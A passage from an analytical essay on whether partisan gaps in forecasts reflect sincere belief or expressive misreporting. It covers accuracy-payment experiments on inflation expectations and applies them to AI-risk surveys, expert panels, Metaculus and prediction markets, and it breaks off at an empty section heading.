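Rholes and Wabitsch (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *When Talk Isn't Cheap*. They surveyed 1,000 Americans in September 2024, when Biden was president, and 1,017 in late March 2025, two months after Trump's inauguration. About 500 people took part in both surveys. Everyone forecast inflation over the next 12 months.

All participants got $2 at once and a second payment a year later. For people on a flat fee, the second payment was $4 whatever they had said. For the others it depended on accuracy, under a rule from Drobot, Puzzello and colleagues (2024), in *Incentivizing Inflation Expectations*, an earlier study that Rholes and Wabitsch also worked on:

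payment = $10 × 2^(−error),

where the error is in percentage points. A perfect forecast earns $10, a forecast that is one point off earns $5, and one that is five points off earns 31 cents. The researchers set the amounts so that people in every group could expect to earn about the same. The groups therefore differed only in whether accuracy counted.

Democrats and Republicans who were paid a flat fee expected much higher inflation when the other party held the White House. The Democrats' mean forecast was 2.1% under Biden and 14.9% under Trump. The Republicans' mean forecast was 7.3% under Biden and −1.6% (falling prices) under Trump. Accuracy payments narrowed the gap in both surveys, and Rholes and Wabitsch estimate that they removed about 70% of it.

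That estimate uses the Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far apart two sets of answers are. If each party had the same number of respondents, the distance would be the average difference between forecasts of the same rank, with each party's forecasts sorted from lowest to highest. In September 2024 the distance was 8.6 points with flat fees and 2.2 with accuracy payments, a reduction of 75%. In March 2025 it was 18.2 and 6.1, a reduction of 66%.

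Payment had the most effect on supporters of the party out of power, Republicans in 2024 and Democrats in 2025. Rholes and Wabitsch argue that fixed ideologies or different news sources wouldn't produce an effect that switched parties within six months. They conclude that most of the gap was "cheap talk", their term for misreporting. The switch is good evidence that party loyalty affected the answers, but it doesn't show that people knew their answers were false, since payment can also change a conclusion they sincerely reached because it suited them. Rholes and Wabitsch don't allow for this, because they define cheap talk as what vanishes under payment and motivated reasoning as what survives it. Drobot and colleagues attribute the effect of payment to attention and effort, since people with money at stake rounded their forecasts less and spent longer on them.

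### Why the two results differ

The March 2025 survey and Graham's took place within weeks of each other, and both recruited through Prolific, an online platform. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference in their results, since a 70% reduction would have brought Graham's gap down to 0.13 standard deviations, far below the 0.38 he found in a sample of more than 2,500.

One reason is how the researchers measured the gap. The data that Rholes and Wabitsch report give quite different reductions depending on the measure:

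| Gap between the parties' inflation forecasts | September 2024, flat fee → accuracy payment | March 2025, flat fee → accuracy payment |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein distance | 8.6 → 2.2 points (75% smaller) | 18.2 → 6.1 points (66% smaller) |
| Difference in means | 5.1 → 2.2 points (57% smaller) | 16.5 → 6.9 points (58% smaller) |
| Difference in medians | 1.0 → 0.1 points (90% smaller) | 3.2 → 2.0 points (38% smaller) |

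A few enormous forecasts strongly affect the mean and the Wasserstein distance but barely change the median. In March 2025 the median Democrat without an accuracy payment expected 5% inflation, about a third of the Democrats' mean. Rholes and Wabitsch limit the influence of such forecasts by replacing the top and bottom 5% with the values at those cutoffs. But they set the cutoffs separately for each party, survey and payment group, so a group with more extreme answers also has more extreme cutoffs. They got similar results with looser and stricter cutoffs. Outliers can't be the whole explanation, since the median gap almost disappeared in September 2024, though it was only one point to begin with.

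Someone who forecasts 60% inflation may be protesting against the president or may have misunderstood the question, and paying for accuracy discourages both kinds of answer. Drobot and colleagues found that, across respondents of all parties, payment cut the mean forecast from 6.1% to 2.7% and the standard deviation from 23.8 to 17.0. A similar drop in spread could hide an effect of payment in Graham's results, because he measured the partisan gap in standard deviations. If payment shrinks the gap and the spread by the same proportion, and the researcher divides each group's gap by that group's own spread, the result is the same for the paid and unpaid groups.

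Rholes and Wabitsch also ignore the sign of the forecast in their main regressions, so 10% inflation counts the same as a 10% fall in prices. They reason that a central bank would dislike both, and that upward and downward corrections would otherwise cancel out. But a Democrat who says 10% and a Republican who says −10% disagree by 20 percentage points, and without the signs they appear to agree. The results were similar when the researchers kept the signs.

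The effect of payment may also depend on which statistic people are forecasting. Drobot and colleagues cite studies in which payment made no difference to forecasts of recession or unemployment but moved inflation forecasts closer to the experts'. Graham's main figure combines inflation with unemployment and growth, so an effect confined to inflation might not show up in it. He could check by estimating the effect of the bonus on each statistic separately, although the inflation answers were the least stable of the three. Rholes and Wabitsch can't make this comparison because they paid only for inflation forecasts.

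Some of the disagreement about inflation was probably sincere. Binder, Couture and Smit also found that Republicans expected much lower inflation than Democrats after Trump took office. Explaining their expectations in their own words, consumers pointed to tariffs and Trump himself. A Democrat who thinks tariffs raise prices could honestly forecast 4% inflation while a Republican forecasts 2%. Those were the two parties' median forecasts in March 2025 when respondents were paid for accuracy.

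The effect of the prize's size is harder to assess. Rholes and Wabitsch offered more money and rewarded every improvement, while Graham's respondents had to give the correct number to be paid. The year's delay makes the larger prize worth slightly less. At the discount rate the researchers assume, $10 in a year is worth $8 today. Neither study was designed to compare prize amounts, but Rholes and Wabitsch's data allow a partial comparison. Some participants knew that their first forecast would determine their payment. Others made two forecasts and knew that one would be picked at random to count, which halved the expected stake on the first. Among people outside the president's party, the full stake made forecasts 7.0 points less extreme and the half stake 5.6 points. Since the effect was only a fifth smaller with half the stake, the size of the prize probably explains less of the disagreement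 than the measure and the statistic do.

### Whether reputation works like payment

Public forecasters have a reputation to lose, which might keep them honest without payment. The Wall Street Journal's survey of economists allows a rough test of this because it prints their names. *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert, 2025) matched the forecasters to parties using campaign donations, voter registration and employment history. According to Lakdawala, this was possible for 122 of more than 300 economists.

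From 1986 to 2023, Republican economists forecast 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points more GDP growth than Democratic ones under Republican presidents, according to Wake Forest University's *Are professional economists truly objective when forecasting GDP?* (2025). That gap is 10 to 15% of average growth over the period. Under Democratic presidents, the two groups made almost identical forecasts. Republican economists were also less accurate when their own party held the White House, so the gap doesn't come from better information.

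Kay and colleagues found no party gap in economists' forecasts of inflation, unemployment or interest rates, whereas ordinary Americans paid a flat fee disagree enormously about inflation. Concern for their reputations may reduce partisan bias among economists, as Rholes and Wabitsch's payments did among the public. Expertise is an equally good explanation, and no experiment has varied economists' reputational stakes to test between the two. General political knowledge doesn't seem to be enough, since *Knowledgeable Partisans and Inflation Expectations* (Farhart and Struby, 2025) found the widest party gap among the people who knew most about politics.

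To explain why economists disagree only about growth, Kay and colleagues use a model in which a forecaster combines evidence with a prior view that depends partly on politics:

forecast = (1 − w) × evidence + w × prior view.

The weight w on the prior view is larger when the evidence is noisier. Suppose a Republican and a Democrat see the same evidence, but their prior views of growth are one percentage point apart. If GDP data are so noisy that w is 0.35, their forecasts differ by 0.35 points. If inflation is easier to predict and w is 0.05, the same gap in prior views makes their forecasts differ by only 0.05 points, which would be hard to detect. These weights are invented. The researchers found that Republican forecasters became more optimistic when tax cuts were in the news, which suggests that the prior view is about how tax cuts affect growth.

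In this account the economists are sincere, and Lakdawala calls the influence of their politics unconscious. But publishing forecasters' names can reward misreporting as well as accuracy. In an early draft of the same paper, Kay, Ryngaert and colleagues (2023) note that economists join the survey partly for prestige and marketing. They also cite research finding that the forecasters whose wages depended most on publicity strayed furthest from the consensus. A bank's economist might therefore shade a growth forecast to get noticed, and we can't tell from the party gap alone whether anyone did.

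AI forecasters who publish under their own names have the same mixed incentives. If the model applies to them, their politics and prior views will influence their forecasts most on questions such as extinction, where the evidence is thinnest. Concern for their reputation will also do the least to keep them accurate on those questions, because nobody will be able to check the answer.

### Copying the design for AI questions

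To copy the experiment, a survey organizer needs questions that a public source will settle within about a year and on which the camps disagree. For example, the survey could ask for the highest score any publicly available model will reach on a particular benchmark by December 31. The organizer also needs to know which camp each person belongs to, for instance from their views on regulating AI. It is best to ask about this in an earlier survey, as Graham and Yair did with party affiliation. Asking just before the forecast may change the forecast, and if the question comes afterwards, the payment may affect the answer.

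The organizer would then randomly assign half of each camp to a flat fee and half to an accuracy payment. Both groups would have the same average earnings and payment date. The halving rule is easy to explain for a numerical forecast such as a benchmark score, provided the organizer adjusts how large an error halves the payment.

Forecasts given as probabilities need a different payment rule. After their first forecast, Rholes and Wabitsch's participants spread 100% over several ranges of inflation, and some of them earned $10 times the probability they had put on the range that occurred. Drobot and colleagues, who used the same rule, acknowledge that it doesn't strictly reward honesty. Someone who thinks one range has a 60% chance and another 40% can expect $5.20 if she reports those numbers, but $6 if she puts everything on the likelier range. The organizer should use the Brier score instead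 and pay, for example, $10 × (1 − score). If she thinks an event has a 60% chance, she can then expect $7.60 for saying 60% and $6 for saying 100%. Even so, if she believed the chance was 5% and said 15%, she would lose only 10 cents on average.

Asking respondents about their own lives would provide a useful comparison. Wang, Koh and Monninger (2026), in *Seeing the Economy through Colored Glasses*, studied 12 US presidential elections and found that Americans' expectations for the national economy reversed when the White House changed parties, while expectations for their own finances barely moved. An organizer could ask programmers how much of their own code AI will write in a year, and how much of the whole industry's. If the camps disagreed only about the industry, their forecasts for it would deserve more suspicion, although the camps might also do different kinds of work.

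The sample has to be large. Suppose two camps' average forecasts are 10 percentage points apart and answers within each camp have a standard deviation of 25 points. The organizer then needs about 1,600 people, 400 in each of the four groups, for an 80% chance of detecting a 70% reduction in the gap. Detecting a 25% reduction, the average in Graham's reanalysis of past experiments, takes about 12,500 people. Asking each person several questions would lower these numbers, but finding no significant effect of payment in a panel of fifty AI experts still wouldn't show that they were sincere. The organizer should also decide in advance whether to compare means or medians, since that choice alone changed the March 2025 reduction from 58% to 38%.

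If forecasters answered honestly about next year's benchmarks, that wouldn't prove they were honest about extinction by 2100. Graham and Yair faced a similar problem, because a Republican could sincerely believe that fraud had decided the election without expecting Trump to return to office as a result. Someone forecasting AI progress could likewise expect a model to pass a test by December, bet on it, and still exaggerate or play down what that means for human survival.

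## Checking surveys and expert panels on AI for expressive answers

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that randomly assigns payment for accuracy, or anonymity, to people answering questions about AI risk. AI Impacts pays the AI researchers it surveys $50 for taking part, whatever they answer. This encourages more people to reply but gives them no reason to be more honest.

Until someone runs that experiment, anyone judging an AI survey has to look for signs of expressive answers in ordinary results, and each sign also has other possible causes.

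| Sign | Why it may point to expressive or advocacy-driven answers | What else it could mean |
|---|---|---|
| The gap between camps shrinks when researchers pay for accuracy or hide names | People drop a flattering answer once it costs them money or loses its audience | Payment makes people think harder, and anonymity lets them be careless |
| Answers bunch at 0, 10, 50 or 99% | 0% and 99% can work as slogans | People round, and many write 50% when they have no idea |
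| Answers to nested questions contradict each other | People express a general attitude each time instead of working out a probability | They didn't notice the connection, or they read the questions differently |
| A small change of wording moves the answers a lot | Without a firm belief, loyalty can decide the answer | People with no loyalties also lack firm beliefs |
| Forecasts track policy preferences | People pick the number that supports their policy | People pick the policy that fits their number |
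| Few people respond | People with a cause are more likely to reply | Busy people ignore surveys whatever they think |

A useful comparison is how the same people answer a question on which nobody has taken a side. The AI Impacts survey also includes a question about when AI will be able to fold laundry. If researchers round those answers as heavily as their estimates of the chance of extinction, the rounding is probably just a habit.

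### Who replies

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In October 2025 it still listed the 2024 results as coming soon, so the newest published edition is from 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes that edition in full. The survey went to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 15% took part.

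Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, worked out what a low response rate could do in a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024). About 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Suppose worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as the rest. If x is the true share of worried researchers, then

3x / (3x + 1 − x) = 0.4,

which gives x ≈ 0.18. Christiano rounds this to 20%, half the published figure. Every respondent in this example is sincere.

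The factor of three is hypothetical, and AI Impacts has good evidence that the real factor is smaller. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered a first question reached the end, so few people left in protest when extinction came up. Only 10% said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. One known bias lowers the survey's estimate of extinction risk, because people who did their undergraduate degree in Asia were less likely than average to reply, and those who did reply gave higher median chances of extinction.

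Some people refuse to take part for reasons of advocacy. In 2024 AI Impacts let people who declined explain why, and 12 did. Two of them mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as campaigns to slow AI down. Twelve people out of tens of thousands are too few to show how common this is, but refusing can influence a published number in a way that no analysis of the answers will detect.

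Selection may also affect timelines. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about AI's potential. If so, the surveys would show human-level AI arriving sooner than the profession as a whole expects.

Other surveys have lower response rates. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey of over 4,000 researchers, with a response rate of 4% according to AI Impacts. It asked "What worries you most about AI?", and the centre concluded that existential risk wasn't the biggest worry for most respondents. This doesn't contradict the AI Impacts result, because a researcher can sincerely put extinction at 5% when asked for a number and still name misinformation as her biggest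 worry.

### Round numbers, means and medians

The mean of 16.2% on the AI Impacts extinction question is far above the median of 5% because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities. Some of them may have been exaggerating, but sincere pessimists would raise the mean in the same way.

The median is less affected than the mean when people who are already above it exaggerate. If ten people in a group of a hundred believe 20% and write 90%, the mean rises by seven percentage points and the median doesn't move. But someone who believes 3% and writes 10% can shift a median that lies between those numbers, and if answers are rounded, a few such people may be enough to move it.

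In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues randomly gave each researcher one of three versions of the extinction question. The first asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by AI, the second about the same outcome caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the third about the first outcome happening within 100 years. The medians were 5%, 10% and 5%, and the shares of people who gave at least 10% were 47%, 51% and 41%. Because so many answers were either 5% or 10%, the median jumped from one to the other when the share passed half. The four-point difference in shares between the first two versions is small enough to be chance.

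A reader should therefore ask for the whole distribution, or at least the share of people above a few fixed levels. Bunching also hides differences at the bottom of the scale. AI Impacts suspects that many respondents who wrote 0% or 1% meant a tiny fraction of a percent. The difference hardly affects a median of 5%, but it would greatly change an average of log odds.

### Nested questions and changes of wording

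Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so no one should give a higher answer to the second version of the question than to the first. But different people answered each version, so the medians of 5% and 10% don't show that any individual contradicted themselves.

Another pair of questions allows a better check. Nearly everyone also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, which the survey defines as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The effects ranged from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Respondents gave the worst effect a mean of 9%, well below the 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment. The 9% should have been at least as high as the 16.2%, because the question assumes that the machines exist and the worst category includes other terrible outcomes, unless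 respondents think the main danger comes from weaker AI.

The format is a likely reason. Someone who puts 90% on disaster in the second kind of question has only 10% left for everything else, and having to write that down may discourage both expressive and careless answers. Since most respondents answered both questions and the anonymized data are public, an analyst could count how many people contradicted themselves and check whether those people also held the strongest views about AI policy. If the contradictions were spread evenly across the sample, that would suggest confusion rather than expressive answering.

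Wording affects timeline forecasts most. In 2023, the combined forecast was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. Among researchers asked instead when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, the date was 2116, 69 years later. An occupation consists of tasks, so the dates should be close. However, the occupation question came after several others about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem harder.

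Even the choice between asking for a date and asking for a probability changes the answers. Some people named the year by which they expected a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, and their answers averaged 17 years away. Others gave the probability for fixed years, and their answers implied a 50% chance in 34 years.

These wording effects are hard to explain as cheerleading, because nobody has an obvious reason to promote AI when asked about tasks and play it down when asked about occupations. An advocate promoting a particular date would probably give a similar one under either wording, so large wording effects are mild evidence against advocacy. But they also show that many researchers have no settled date in mind, which leaves more room for expressive answers, as the model from Bullock and colleagues predicts.

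The way analysts combine answers also affects the forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls 2047 a median estimate, but Grace and colleagues calculated it by fitting a curve to each person's answers and averaging the curves. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* merges the task and occupation questions and reports the median expert instead, who gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. A campaigner could cite the same survey for a 50% chance by 2047 or a 20% chance by 2048, even if every respondent answered sincerely.

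The largest wording effect appeared among the public. During the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, the organizers asked college graduates for the chance that AI would cause human extinction. Some gave a percentage. Others first saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". The second group's answers were nearly a million times lower. AI Impacts doubts that this carries over to its respondents, because those who had thought most about the subject gave risk estimates similar to or slightly higher than the others'. That seems a fair reply, but nobody has tried the "1 in X" version on AI researchers, though it would be cheap to do.

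### Forecasts that match what people want

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 replied. Their answers fell into two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool, thought others overstated catastrophic risks, and wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner. Field defined AGI as AI better at scientific research than the best humans. People in the second cluster expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own and favored caution.

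On a 1-to-5 scale of agreement that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, people who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 and those who never wanted it averaged 1.8. Some may have adopted the technical view that suited their policy, but believing that AI can be turned off is also a good reason to want AGI soon. Answers also differed by profession, and the cause is equally unclear. AI safety researchers mostly rejected the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated (1.6), while people in industry leaned toward it (3.6). Each group's answer helps to justify its work, but people also choose their work because of what they believe. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship program.

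A more useful check is whether people ever give answers that are awkward for their own side. In Field's survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The statements are compatible, but someone who only wanted to show support for one side would probably have rejected one of them.

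The AI Impacts data give stronger evidence about expressive answers. Grace and colleagues found that 68% of researchers surveyed in 2023 thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones. Respondents answering only to support their side would have given the opposite outcome no chance. Some could still have exaggerated by a few points, but it is unlikely that most of the sample was simply taking sides.

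Researchers' views may have changed since 2023, when only 35% said slower AI progress would make them more optimistic about humanity's future. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The questions and samples differ, so the two figures don't measure a trend. But if more researchers now have a policy to promote, organizers can't assume that the older evidence that respondents answer sincerely still holds.

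### Party differences among the US public

Ordinary Americans divide by party much less on AI than on most of the subjects in the survey experiments. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a Politico poll of 2,064 adults in September 2026. Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 70% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would eventually destroy humanity, as did 60% of Trump voters. The gap was slightly wider on policy, with 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters in favor of a pause. Peterson and Iyengar found gaps of mostly 30 to 50 percentage points on the disputed political facts they studied.

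Other polls from 2026 had similar results. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that 64% of adults held that view in October and that the worry crossed party lines. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that majorities of likely voters in both parties favored mandatory safety standards. The institute is a policy group, so its exact questions are worth reading, but its result is consistent with the others.

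A survey organizer therefore can't use party membership to identify the AI camps, and party loyalty is unlikely to explain much of what the public says about AI risk. That could change, because Trump has dismissed the warnings, and the Florida study of mail voters suggests that his attacks on a practice can affect what his supporters report, even about themselves. Repeating the question over several years would show whether the ten-point gap grows.

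Some people may answer carelessly even when party gaps are small. In the Politico poll, 17% of Americans called it "almost certain" that AI would eventually destroy humanity. Some may have chosen the strongest option to express alarm, while others may have taken "eventually" to cover thousands of years. Asking the same people for the probability that this happens by 2100 would help distinguish the two groups.

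### The gap between experts and superforecasters

The best-known disagreement among forecasters comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 169 people, some of them experts on threats to humanity and the rest superforecasters. With so few people, the medians for extinction caused by AI are uncertain. The AI experts' median was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%, but Grace and colleagues give overlapping 95% confidence intervals of 0.49 to 10% for the AI experts and 0.10 to 0.75% for the superforecasters.

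According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), participants could earn bonuses for writing persuasive arguments and accurately predicting what other participants would forecast. They could not earn money for being right about extinction. Paying for persuasive arguments rewards skill at advocacy, but few participants changed their minds.

Selection could explain part of the gap. Readers of the announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI is common among effective altruists. One participant also wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn.

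In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute followed up with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. According to its summary of *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the institute chose 22 people because they disagreed. Eleven were experts worried about AI, all recommended by effective altruists or staff at the project's funder. The other eleven were skeptics, including nine superforecasters. For eight weeks they read, argued and looked for "cruxes", events by 2030 that would change their minds about AI risk by 2100.

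At the start, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 25% in the concerned group and 0.10% among the skeptics. At the end, it was 20% and 0.12%. The institute recruited people from the extremes, so these figures don't measure how far apart experts are in general. They are useful as a close look at two camps that had plenty of time to explain themselves. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

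The lack of movement is consistent with both sincere and insincere answers. Someone who misreports has no reason to change her answer when she hears a good argument, because the argument doesn't alter what she gains from misreporting. Someone with a deep and honest disagreement may not change her answer either.

The other answers are more informative. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with medians of 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the concerned. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a large fall in population or well-being, the skeptics put the chance of a terrible outcome at 30% and the concerned group put it at 40%. The skeptics expected that in 2450 AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the concerned group expected this in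 2045. Some skeptics described a 1% risk as high.

A skeptic who wanted to make AI look safe would be unlikely to give a 30% chance of disaster. Different worldviews explain the pattern better. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group started from what happened to large mammals when a more intelligent species arrived. People who reason in these ways can sincerely disagree by a wide margin about 2100 while agreeing about the distant future.

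There are two good objections to this reading. First, newspapers quote the chance of catastrophe by 2100, so a strategic forecaster could skew that number and answer the other questions truthfully. Second, a worldview can come from congenial inference. The institute found that one of the best cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. It thinks people would mostly treat such a change as a sign of new evidence, but accepts that some might just follow their friends.

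More recent evidence also counts against the idea that superforecasters simply belong to a camp that plays AI down. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the same institute's monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. In spring 2026 the survey asked when AI would reliably complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. The survey counted AGI as achieved only when most of the panel agreed that it existed. Superforecasters expected this in 2047 and experts in 2050, assuming it happened before 2100, which both groups considered 80% likely.

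In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), superforecasters gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Experts gave 62% and the public 35%. These aren't the same experts as in 2022, and such an event is far less severe than extinction. Still, if superforecasters were reassuring people out of loyalty, they should have given a lower number than the experts here too.

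The panel's catastrophe forecasts are also consistent with each other, since they are higher for longer periods and broader causes. A catastrophe here means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. If AI progress is slow until 2030, the median expert puts the chance that AI causes one at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%, and the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 is 15%. The round figures make the exact ratios less reliable, since the fivefold increase from 2% to 10% may partly reflect people's preference for those two numbers.

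These forecasts also show how much honest disagreement can come from expectations about the speed of progress. If we ignore the panel's middle scenario, someone who accepts both medians should give 8.4% for 2100 if they think rapid progress is 80% likely, and 3.6% if they think it is 20% likely. That difference is roughly a factor of two, far smaller than the gap between 20% and 0.12%. Similarly, the adversarial collaboration found that one of its best cruxes for 2030 would be expected to close only about 5% of that gap.

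### If part of the gap were insincere

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the gap in the adversarial collaboration contained as much insincerity as the partisan gaps in the American experiments. The odds of an event are p/(1−p), so 20% is odds of 0.25 and 0.12% is odds of about 0.0012. The first is about 208 times the second. On the log-odds scale, removing a share s of the gap leaves a ratio of

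208^(1−s).

If a quarter of the gap disappears, as in Graham's reanalysis, the ratio falls to about 55. If 70% disappears, as in the inflation forecasts of Rholes and Wabitsch, it falls to about 5. Either way, the groups would still disagree about the risk. But the numbers that remain depend on who had been misreporting:

| Who had been shading | A quarter of the gap removed | 70% of the gap removed |
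|---|---|---|
| Only the concerned group | 6.2% against 0.12% | 0.6% against 0.12% |
| Only the skeptics | 20% against 0.45% | 20% against 4.8% |
| Both equally | 11.4% against 0.23% | 3.7% against 0.8% |

If the payment closed 70% of the gap between the two camps, their honest forecasts could both be below 1%, or they could be 5% and 20%. A government couldn't tell which if researchers reported only how much the gap shrank. They would also need to publish each camp's answers with and without the payment.

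## Checking forecasting platforms and prediction markets on AI

AI researchers who answer a survey earn the same whatever they write, but forecasting platforms reward accuracy, which should discourage expressive forecasts. Metaculus collects probabilities and dates from volunteers, awards points for accuracy and publishes a running median. Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi are prediction markets, where people buy Yes or No shares in an event. A share pays a fixed amount if its buyer is right and nothing otherwise. If a Yes share that pays $1 costs 30 cents, people usually read the price as a 30% probability. Polymarket and Kalshi use real money, while Manifold mostly uses play money called mana.

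### What an exaggeration costs

On a yes-or-no question, Metaculus' basic score is

score = 100 × (1 + log₂ q),

where q is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of someone who believes an event is 80% likely. She can expect 28 points if she says 80%, but a loss of 34 if she says 99%. By the same formula, someone who believes 5% can expect 71 points for saying so, 64 for saying 15%, and 50 for saying 0.1%, the lowest answer Metaculus accepts. Rounding a small risk down to almost nothing costs her about three times as much as tripling it.

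Points on Metaculus bring rank and medals, with gold for the top 1% according to its *Medals FAQ*, and some tournaments pay prizes. But a score can take decades to arrive and may then be tiny. Metaculus averages each score over a question's whole scheduled life and counts any time after an early resolution as zero. Its main question on general AI opened in 2020 and closes in December 2199. If the answer turns out to be July 2032, only 12 of those 179 years will count, so a forecaster will keep about a fifteenth of her average score up to that date and lose few points by exaggerating.

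Manifold users can expect to lose little mana by pushing a price moderately away from what they believe. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, describe the pricing formula and simulate a typical market that starts at 50%. Under that formula, raising the price to 55% takes about 105 mana. A buyer who privately believes 50% can expect to get about 100 back, so she loses about 5 mana on average. When the researchers ran their experiment in early 2024, 5 mana was worth 5 cents as a donation to charity. Manifold then cut the donation rate by a factor of ten. Users also care about leaderboards and their published accuracy, which may restrain them more than the loss of mana does.

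Cash markets impose the largest penalty. In November 2026, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* offered Yes shares in a valuation of $1.50 to $1.75 trillion for 68.3 cents. Someone who gave that range a 50% chance but bought a share to show faith in the company would expect to lose 18 cents, or 27% of her stake. The market closes by the end of 2027, so she would also learn the result fairly soon.

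An advocate may think such a loss is worthwhile if enough people see the price. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI is showing Kalshi's World Cup odds inside ChatGPT* that ChatGPT had begun displaying Kalshi's prices for football matches. If it did the same for AI questions, campaigners on both sides would gain more from moving those prices.

### Metaculus dates for general AI

Metaculus counts general AI as achieved when a single system can, among other things, pass a two-hour Turing test against hostile questioners and assemble a car from instructions. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the median forecast moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 in the year to early 2023. Later copies of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) show the median at April 2030 in February 2025 and at July 2032 in August 2025.

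Expressive forecasting is a poor explanation for a 25-year shift within one year, because people rarely change sides that fast. New evidence about AI probably explains more of the shift, and new participants may explain some. Between February and August 2025, the number of forecasters rose from 1,499 to 1,741, and the median forecast moved two years further into the future. We can't tell from the published median whether existing forecasters changed their minds or new ones disagreed with them. Metaculus could find out by comparing the February and August forecasts of people who made both.

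Metaculus forecasters also expect general AI much sooner than the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, whose median in April and May 2026 was 2050. In early 2026, TechBullion reported Metaculus' median as 2033. Manifold's copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, had an expected year of 2036 in April, from only 23 traders. That figure is a mean, which a few very late dates can raise, so it may not conflict with the Metaculus median.

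The panel was answering a different question from the one on Metaculus. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) gives the panel's definition as AI that beats the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times what a human costs. This definition leaves out the robotics that Metaculus requires but covers far more kinds of work, so we can't say how much of the 17-year gap comes from the definitions.

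Selection probably accounts for some of the early dates on forecasting platforms. Samotsvety (2023), a forecasting group with a strong track record, warned that members who find AI important might have been more likely to join its AGI forecast. The same could happen on any platform where people choose their questions. Early dates don't necessarily reflect hype, though. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that most groups had expected slower progress than occurred.

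Resolved questions offer a more direct but weak check. In an older analysis, Metaculus staff scored 64 yes-or-no questions about AI. The community's average Brier score was 0.207, better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. On 88 questions about dates and quantities, its error was 0.096 on a comparable scale, against 0.172 for a forecast that treats every value in the range as equally likely. The forecasts therefore contained real information, but exaggerating a probability by ten percentage points worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.01, and chance alone can easily move an average over 64 questions by twice that. A better test for slant would compare how often events happened with how often the community expected them, separately for the questions where each camp would welcome a Yes.

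Cash prices on AGI can mislead even when the forecasts behind them aren't expressive. TechBullion reported a 40% chance on Kalshi in January 2026 that OpenAI would achieve AGI by 2030, and 9% on Polymarket for AGI by 2027. These prices don't contradict each other, because the deadlines differ. Traders also have to guess how the platform will interpret its rules. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes people who were essentially right but lost their bets because of the small print. A price of 40% therefore combines a forecast about AI with a forecast about the platform's ruling.

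### Markets that can't pay the winners

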